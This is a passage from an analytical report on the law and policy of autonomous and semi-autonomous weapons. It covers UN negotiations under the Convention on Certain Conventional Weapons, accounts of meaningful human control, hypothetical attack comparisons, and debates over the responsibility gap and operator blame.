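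It does mean he has to settle more before launch. If he knows the link will probably fail, the harm he should expect includes what might happen during the part of the flight he won't see. On the invented busy street, where something relevant changes once a minute on average, the chance of at least one change in the 45 seconds when nobody can respond is 1 − e^(−0.75), or about 53%. That the street was empty when he last looked would therefore be a weak defense of the attack.

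The duty to choose suitable weapons might also require him to use a weapon with a more reliable link, if he has one that would do the job. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones, so a unit under fire need not wait for a better drone to arrive.

The rule on surrender is harder to apply. The protocol protects anyone who, in the circumstances, "should be recognized" as having given up the fight. Suppose a soldier designated as a target raises his hands after the link has failed, and the drone's camera records it but no person sees it. The protocol doesn't settle whether he should have been recognised as surrendering. According to the Pentagon's law of war manual, these duties bind people, not weapons. On that view, what matters is what the operator or commander should have foreseen. The drawback is that an army could reduce what its soldiers are obliged to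 notice by giving them weapons that show them less.

In a coordinated group, the duties apply to each attack separately, however many robots one person commands. An operator who receives 12 requests in a minute could argue that checking each one properly was not feasible. Under a reasonable reading of the duty to take precautions, his commander would be at fault for giving him so many robots to supervise. It would be much harder to show that the operator was at fault.

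### The experts' text in Geneva

Existing law therefore constrains these weapons but has no rule specifically for machines that select targets. Governments have met since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to discuss whether to add one. This treaty, adopted in 1980, has separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

A group of government experts took over the discussions in 2017. According to the agenda in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the group's task was to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so the result could become a binding treaty or a political declaration. It held its last session under that mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Anews reports that the experts reached consensus on the elements but left their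 legal status open.

Much of the argument concerned human control. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that in September 2025 delegations were debating the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", a phrase in the chair's draft. The phrase looks like a compromise between "judgment", the American word, and "control", the word treaty supporters want, while "context-appropriate" keeps the flexibility that the United States has always insisted on. The experts went on drafting for another year, so the phrase is a good guide to what they were arguing about, but the wording they agreed in 2026 may differ.

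The definition determines which weapons the standard applies to. The June 2026 draft that Sari quoted left out systems whose users determine the "specific target or group of targets". If the agreed elements keep that exclusion, they won't cover the soldier's drone, or a swarm that a commander sends against one tank formation. Semi-autonomous weapons would then be exempt from both the Pentagon's senior review and any new treaty, and only the general laws of war and each army's own rules would govern what happens after the user designates a target.

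This has some logic, since a person has already chosen the target. But it gives armies a reason to describe a loose designation as a group. An army could call every vehicle in a valley one "group of targets" and claim that its users had determined the target, when they had specified only a category and an area.

In an August working paper on the July draft, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the definition "workable and principled" and urged governments not to narrow it. The ICRC (2026) also asked for two additions to the draft, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and a rule restricting other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature".

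Military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, are military however they are used. The ammunition truck is a military objective only because of how the enemy is using it. Under the Red Cross proposal, a person could still designate that truck and let a drone pursue it, but no army could send out an autonomous weapon to find such trucks on its own. People would therefore make the judgements that depend most on context. The proposal would also rule out some attacks that are lawful today, which would hinder armies that want to strike supply lines deep behind the front.

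### The November conference

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva for five days and ended early on 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it start negotiations on new rules, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, a report by the Singapore broadcaster CNA. They did not succeed. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

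The conference instead gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument. They can also recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said the work would clarify which weapons the laws of war allow governments to prohibit and which they can regulate.

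Supporters of a treaty disagreed about how much of a setback this was. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", Anews reports. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

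The new wording goes further than the old mandate, because the experts now have to develop an instrument and not just elements of one. But it doesn't oblige any government to accept binding rules, and the countries that opposed them in November will still be able to block them in 2028.

### What the governments want

Support for a treaty has grown quickly, though the published counts measure different things. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to move towards negotiations based on the experts' text. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70, including 66 of the convention's 128 parties. During the November conference, the coalition published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, and Reuters also put the number at around 100. In October, 163 countries backed a General Assembly committee's resolution calling for the negotiation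 of an instrument, a weaker commitment than support for binding rules.

Most supporters want to ban some autonomous weapons and limit others. Stop Killer Robots would prohibit those that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrict the rest. The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex assessments the law requires, and warns that without a ban, autonomous weapons that target people could become easier for armed groups and criminals to get. The Red Cross bases its case on predictability, arguing that if users can't foresee what a weapon will hit or limit its effects, they can't apply the rules that protect civilians.

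The United States replies that autonomy can help with that problem. In a March 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it stated that automated functions for identifying, tracking, selecting and engaging targets can allow weapons to strike "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". The United States prefers voluntary commitments over a treaty. Its 2021 proposal for a code of conduct won little support. In 2023 it issued a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which 58 countries had endorsed by November 2024.

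Russia opposed binding rules more openly than anyone else in November, and campaigners blame it for most of the obstruction. In papers for the expert group over the years, it has argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, that autonomous weapons could make fewer errors than human operators, and that people should keep control over them, with each state choosing the form of that control. The Reuters report carried by The News International as *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) names Israel as another opponent.

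The American and Russian claim about accuracy is plausible for the last stretch of an attack, when a machine steers to a target a person has already chosen. It is much less certain for selecting targets. If autonomous selection does spare civilians, the governments that hold the test results could strengthen their case by publishing them, but very few such results are public so far. The lack of published results also weakens opponents' predictions of harm, although the case for a ban on targeting people also rests on a moral objection that better accuracy would not remove.

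If the experts fail again, the supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, where no single country could block it. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and for cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia joined either treaty.

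## How semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons compare on human control

Hardly anyone in the treaty debate wants weapons outside human control, but people disagree about how much a person must know and be able to do for control to count as meaningful. A semi-autonomous weapon is not automatically under more meaningful control than a fully autonomous one.

### What makes control meaningful

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on UK government policy. According to Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, the group originally proposed that the people who plan and carry out an attack need adequate information about the target, its surroundings, the aim of the mission and the weapon's effects, that one of them must take a positive action to start the attack, and that they must be accountable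 for the outcome. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the group with putting human control at the centre of the discussion by arguing that the law should require it for every individual attack.

Article 36 (2016) later based the idea of meaningful human control on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts him, without understanding what is going on, isn't really in control. Critics called "meaningful" vague, and the group replied that any other adjective, such as "appropriate", would leave the same question open until governments settle what people have to know and do.

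The group also ties control to the legal idea of an attack. The laws of war require people to judge each attack, so in its view a machine can't go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. It fears that armies using autonomous weapons will be tempted to call a whole operation one attack, which might then look acceptable overall despite including unlawful strikes. It also argues that in equally complex surroundings, operating over a larger area or for longer always reduces control, because the result is harder to foresee. When complexity differs, a large stretch of open sea may be easier to understand than a small area on land.

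Horowitz and Scharre started from weapons that armies already use. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range knows only what his sensors and computers tell him, and a computer guides the missile, yet Horowitz and Scharre consider him in control. They contrast him with a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on, and knows nothing about the weapon it fires or what the weapon will hit. From such comparisons they derive three elements:

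- The operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to make sure that what they are doing is lawful.
- Design, testing and training give them effective control over how they use it.

None of this requires that anyone be able to stop the weapon after launch. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want strict limits, demanded that ability in 2014, along with "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area. Horowitz and Scharre object that nobody could call back a thrown rock, and that commanders have lacked a perfect view of the target since at least the catapult. Their objection is a good reason not to demand an abort command for every weapon, but a weaker reason to omit one from a drone that flies for 20 minutes, because more can change in that time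 than before a rock lands. Article 36 takes a middle position, that a system operating for longer may need some means of timely intervention.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) draws on a philosophical theory of free will in which people are responsible for an act if it came from their own way of deciding and that way of deciding responds to reasons. The paper adapts this theory into two conditions for human control of a machine. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the "tracing" condition, what the system does must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible.

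Suppose the soldier marked the truck because it was carrying ammunition, and a family then climbs into the back. He now has a strong reason to stop the attack. While the link works, the soldier and the drone together can respond to that reason, since he can see the family and abort. Once the link fails, the drone responds only to what the truck looks like, so the tracking condition is no longer met, although nothing in the drone has changed. Letting a person stop the weapon is therefore one way to make the system respond to reasons that the software cannot.

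For judging particular attacks, these accounts come down to five tests:

- **Knowledge:** Did a person know what the weapon would hit, why it was a lawful target and who was nearby?
- **Time:** Did that person have long enough to think about it?
- **Power to stop:** Could anyone call off the attack if the facts changed?
- **Predictability:** Could the person foresee what the weapon would do in that place, over that period?
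- **Responsibility:** Is there an identifiable person who understood the weapon and had a real choice?

The accounts differ most over the power to stop. A sensible compromise is to give it more weight the more can change before impact.

### Four attacks compared

Four hypothetical attacks show how the tests work. In the first three, people choose the target, so the weapons are semi-autonomous under the US definition.

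- **Truck:** A soldier studies a truck on live video for a minute and marks it. A drone hits it 10 seconds later.
- **Tank formation:** A commander sends one drone against a particular tank formation 20 minutes away. The link fails on the way, and the drone picks one of the tanks.
- **Convoy:** An operator looks at a convoy of 12 vehicles for a minute and approves an attack on all of it. A coordinated group of drones arrives five minutes later with its link intact and divides up the vehicles.
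- **Radar:** A commander sends a fully autonomous weapon into a fixed area of empty desert for up to 30 minutes. It can attack only one type of air-defence radar, and nobody can contact it after launch.

| Test | Truck | Tank formation | Convoy | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Good | Good at launch, poor at impact | Partial | Good for the type and area, none for the particular radar |
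| Time | Good | Good | Enough for the convoy, too little for each vehicle | Good |
| Power to stop | Little, but little needed | None, and badly needed | Some | None, apart from built-in rules |
| Predictability | High | Low | Low to moderate | High in this desert |
| Responsibility | Clear | Clear for the launch, doubtful for the tank hit | Blurred | Clear |

Human control is strongest in the truck case. The soldier has just seen the truck and its surroundings, and had a minute to consider them. With the 5-second delay assumed earlier, he can respond only to changes in the first half of the flight, but if a relevant change occurs once every 10 minutes, the chance of one in the second half is under 1%. The drone's behaviour is easy to foresee because it follows a single object for a few seconds. The soldier chose the target, so he is responsible if the choice was wrong. These ratings assume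 that he looked at the target himself. If he accepted the software's label without checking it, the ratings for knowledge and responsibility fall sharply.

The commander who chose the tank formation may have had better intelligence and more time than the soldier. But if the situation changes at the same rate, something relevant will probably happen during the 20-minute flight, and with the link down, nobody can act on it. If the tanks scatter, the commander will also find it hard to foresee which one the drone will attack and what will be next to it. He is plainly responsible for sending the weapon on such a long flight with a link that might fail. But he is responsible for its hitting a tank beside a farmhouse he has never seen only if he should have expected something like that.

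With the convoy, the operator has at least seen every vehicle, but at 5 seconds each he can judge only the column as a whole. In the five minutes before the drones arrive, each vehicle has a 39% chance of a relevant change around it, so on average nearly five of the 12 will have one. A stop order can still reach the drones, but the operator can't watch all 12 vehicles at once to know when to give it. He can predict that the group will attack the convoy, but not how or in what order. He is on record as approving the attack, but other people decided how many vehicles he had to judge and how the software would divide them up.

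Nobody has seen the radar that the autonomous weapon will hit, but a hostile radar's signal is most of what makes it a lawful target, so the commander knows more about it than he would about an unseen lorry. His staff had all day to check the area. Nobody can stop the weapon, though it may have a built-in abort rule like the Harpy's. If a relevant change happens around a radar in this desert only once every two hours on average, the chance of one in 30 minutes is about 22%. The commander understood the target type, area and time limit he set, so it is fair to hold him responsible.

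The fully autonomous weapon therefore does better than the convoy attack on time, predictability and responsibility, but worse on knowledge of the individual target and the power to stop. Which of the two is under better control overall depends on how much weight each test gets. The convoy attack is not necessarily under better control just because it is called semi-autonomous.

However, the radar attack's advantage comes from the desert and the radar signal, not from the absence of a human choice. If the same kind of autonomous weapon attacked lorries on a road near a town, it would do worse than the convoy attack on every test except perhaps time. The commander would also have more control over the radar attack if he could see the particular radar and choose it himself. Having a person choose the target adds control when the place and weapon are the same and the person has enough time to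 look. It adds very little if the person is so rushed that he only confirms what the software shows him.

Horowitz offers a similar rule of thumb, that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to imagine autonomous weapons working without making people less accountable. He finds this easier to imagine when the targets are ships and aircraft than when they are individual people, whom software would have to identify as combatants. Article 36 (2024), a campaign group that disagrees with him about most things, draws a similar line. It wants to prohibit systems that target people directly, and to use a mix of prohibitions and positive duties to secure human control over the rest. Under that approach, the radar weapon would probably be regulated, with limits on its area and duration, but it would be illegal if it targeted soldiers.

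### One machine, several categories

The four attacks differ in how people used the weapons as much as in what the weapons could do. Changing the rules for using a machine can move it from one category to another.

Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly run as semi-autonomous or operator-supervised weapons, and they would be fully autonomous if the operator launched them and turned to something else. According to Just Security, Anduril also describes these drones as working in teams under "a single human operator". If the team is large enough, the operator may not have time to approve every attack. An army can then move from one category to the next by adding drones, without anyone deciding to change the rules.

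According to Just Security, the early Switchblade 600's guidance only pursued a target that someone had already selected. Changing the orders would not have made the weapon choose its own targets, because rules can restrict how people use a machine's abilities but can't add new ones.

Users of the Harpy drone normally send it to attack radars in general, not a particular one. If they instead locate one radar and confine the drone to a small area with no others, they have selected that radar, by the Pentagon's reasoning about missiles that lock on after launch. There is then a decent case for calling the attack semi-autonomous rather than fully autonomous.

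A Swedish demonstration in January 2026 shows how small the difference between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons can be. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes a loitering munition from BAE Systems Bofors with software from Scaleout Systems, a Swedish start-up. The drone searched an area, found several possible targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had set the mission's parameters, and *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that the drone relied on a map drawn by people. Someone pressed a button to start the mission, and a pilot stood by to take over.

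If that pilot could stop the strike, the drone was operator-supervised. Without him it would have been fully autonomous, because the software chose the vehicle. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* also says that the onboard logic "selects targets based on mission requirements". However, Tom's Hardware also describes the parameters as set to engage an armoured engineering vehicle. If the organisers knew there was only one in the area, they had more or less chosen it themselves. The drone's ranking of vehicles suggests they had not, because a drone looking for one known vehicle has no need to rank the others. One successful demonstration run is not enough to estimate an error rate.

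The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320. If the drone had shown the pilot its top-ranked vehicle and waited 20 seconds for his approval, it would have been a semi-autonomous weapon and the mission would have taken about 6% longer. A bigger drawback than the delay is that the drone would have needed a working link at that moment, and its developers were advertising that it didn't need one.

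A weapon's capabilities are therefore a poor guide to how much control people have in a particular attack, but they do show how quickly that control could disappear. An inspector can examine a drone's software but not an order that a commander might give next week. Just Security notes that no reports describe the US military fielding offensive fully autonomous weapons, but that the Pentagon has not directly stated that it doesn't. Even if it did, a change of orders would make the statement false for a weapon that has both modes.

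### Is "semi-autonomous" a loophole?

Mark Gubrud, an American physicist who supports a ban, argued in his 2015 *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* essay, *Semi-autonomous and on Their Own*, that the semi-autonomous category is a loophole. He criticises a policy that lets armies develop nearly everything an autonomous weapon needs, as long as an operator nominally selects the target. He also objects to the word "selects". If a missile reaches an area with several ships and must work out which one its operator meant, Gubrud would say that the missile makes the decision that matters.

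The Pentagon's answer to the first complaint is that weapons with both modes need senior review. But a drone that could select targets after a small software update doesn't yet have an autonomous mode, so it can avoid review until somebody proposes the update. By then the army may own thousands of them, and in a war there would be great pressure to approve the change. Gubrud is right that the semi-autonomous category makes the step to full autonomy easier.

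His second complaint is too broad if it covers every homing weapon. All of them have to distinguish the target from its background, and some have done so for decades without much controversy. Horowitz and Scharre argue that a definition that condemned such weapons would be impractical and unlikely to win support. A better test is whether the operator could look at a picture of what the weapon hit and recognize it as the specific target they chose. The soldier who marked the truck could do this. Someone who approved an attack on "the formation" might not be able to, and someone who approved "vehicles in this valley" could not.

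Regulators could close much of the loophole by asking what a weapon would do if nobody approved anything. A weapon that would do nothing is semi-autonomous in a strong sense. If it would attack anyway, requiring a person's approval is only a policy, even if the army sincerely intends to follow it.

### Is it enough that a person chose the target?

Horowitz thinks an informed human decision before the use of force is enough human control. He would even drop the terms humans "in" or "on" the loop, because they suggest continuous oversight that ordinary weapons don't have. He also distinguishes control over the use of force from control over an individual weapon, since a general can control a campaign without being able to steer any of its missiles.

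His argument is most convincing for semi-autonomous weapons used at short range. A rifle bullet also flies without supervision, and nobody thinks the shooter has lost control of it in any morally important sense. If the soldier has looked carefully at the truck and the drone arrives within seconds, supervising the flight would add almost nothing to the soldier's control.

But this argument sets no clear limit on how broad the decision can be. If a decision to attack one truck is enough, a decision to attack a convoy might be enough too, and then a decision to clear a valley of enemy vehicles over the next two days. Each is a human decision by an accountable person. Article 36's concern about stretching the idea of an attack applies here, because a commander who approves the valley can judge only the total expected harm, not whether any particular strike is justified. Horowitz's requirement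 that the decision be informed sets a limit only if the commander must be informed about the things the weapon will actually hit, since a commander can know a great deal about a valley and nothing about a particular vehicle in it.

A person's choice of target gives enough human control if the choice is specific, the person had the means to make it well, and the attack ends before the choice is out of date. Fully autonomous weapons fail the first condition by definition, and many semi-autonomous attacks can fail the other two.

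### The responsibility gap

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known case against autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He starts from the principle that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Suppose an autonomous weapon chooses to kill people who have surrendered. Sparrow considers three candidates for the blame:

- The programmers made a system that can act in ways they could not predict, and may have warned the army about this.
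- The commander sent the weapon but didn't choose its victims, and the more autonomous it is, the less fair it is to blame him for them.
- The machine can't suffer, so there is no sense in which anyone could punish it.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical because none of the three can fairly be held responsible. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) similarly defines a responsibility gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

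The usual reply is that the commander is responsible for taking the risk. If he knows that a weapon attacks the wrong thing one time in 20 and sends it into a town anyway, he is to blame for its errors even if he couldn't predict each one. This reply works well for foreseeable kinds of error but badly for a failure that nobody had reason to expect, which is the case Sparrow had in mind. Yet people also cause deaths in war that are nobody's fault, for example when a shell with a hidden defect falls short. The absence of anyone to blame is regrettable, but it isn't obviously a reason to ban artillery. Sparrow would answer that a shell doesn't choose, so it can't make a decision to kill for which nobody is responsible. That answer depends on whether present-day software "chooses" in a sense that makes this difference, and a program that compares images with stored examples probably doesn't.

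Semi-autonomous weapons narrow the responsibility gap because a person picks the target, but they don't close it. If a drone's link fails and its tracker switches to a similar truck, the soldier didn't choose the truck that the drone hit, and the programmers may have done their work competently. Horowitz and Scharre give the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as a real example of a failure for which it may be that nobody is responsible, even though a crew had approved the engagement that hit the British Tornado. Adding a person to the loop ensures responsibility only if that person has the knowledge and time to decide differently.

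### Whether machines might obey the law better

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that robots might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. He reasoned that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure, and that it doesn't panic or seek revenge. He pointed to a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. His claim is modest in that it compares robots with real soldiers rather than ideal ones.

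To obey the laws of war, a fully autonomous weapon would have to show restraint, recognise surrender, and judge whether the harm to civilians is excessive for the military gain. Engineers might build such a weapon, but no published test has shown a fielded weapon doing either of the last two reliably. *The Need for and Elements of a New Treaty*, a legal chapter in favour of a ban, concludes that fully autonomous weapons "cross the threshold of acceptability", partly because they raise difficulties under the laws of war. Some opponents would object even to a perfectly accurate weapon, because they think a machine should never decide to kill a person.

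Much of what Arkin hopes for is also possible without full autonomy. A drone operator several kilometres away can hold fire when in doubt, because he is not in the drone and can accept losing it. Arkin's design included an "ethical governor", software that would block an attack if it broke the rules. A semi-autonomous weapon could use similar software that could block attacks but never start them. If, for illustration, operators wrongly designated 5% of their targets and the software blocked 60% of those attacks, wrong attacks would fall to 2% of designated targets. The software would also block some lawful attacks, which could get soldiers killed, so commanders might be tempted to turn it off.

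Arkin's argument therefore supports using more software in weapons more strongly than it supports removing the person. To justify removing the person, his supporters would need evidence that the machine alone makes fewer wrong attacks than the person and the machine together. That could be true where operators are so hurried that they approve everything, or so frightened that they override good warnings, and tests could show whether it is.

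### When the operator takes the blame

Sparrow worried that nobody would be responsible, but when several people and a lot of software share command, the danger may be that the wrong person is held responsible. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this in a 2019 article of that title. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a complicated automated system, she argues, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure he had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

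The operator who approved the convoy fits this pattern. If one of the 12 vehicles turns out to be a bus, an investigator who starts from the log will look at him first, because it will record his approval. The log probably won't record that he had 5 seconds per vehicle, that a colleague had already described the convoy to him as military, or that the software had assigned the bus to a drone he wasn't watching.

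Horowitz and Scharre's partial answer is that when several people share an attack, each is responsible for their own part. A pilot who bombs a planned target, for example, need not answer for the people who chose it. That is fair if the parts are separate, but in a coordinated group they often aren't, because one operator's order changes what the software does with another operator's drones. Article 36 would extend accountability beyond the commander of the attack to the wider system that produces and maintains the weapon and supplies the information. That would include the people who decided how many robots one person should supervise, who had far more time to think than the supervisor did.

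The opposite risk is that everyone blames someone else and no one is held responsible. Investigators can avoid both risks by testing whether each person had the knowledge, time and power to stop the strike. An operator who could see the bus, had time to react and approved the strike anyway deserves blame. If he had no realistic chance of noticing the bus, the blame belongs to whoever put him in that position, possibly several people.

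Fully autonomous weapons have an unexpected advantage when a strike is investigated. No operator approved the individual strike, so the investigation has to begin with the commander who chose the area, target type and time limit, and who usually had the most freedom to choose otherwise. A semi-autonomous weapon always has an operator at the screen, which makes it easier for investigators to blame the operator without examining the commander's decisions.
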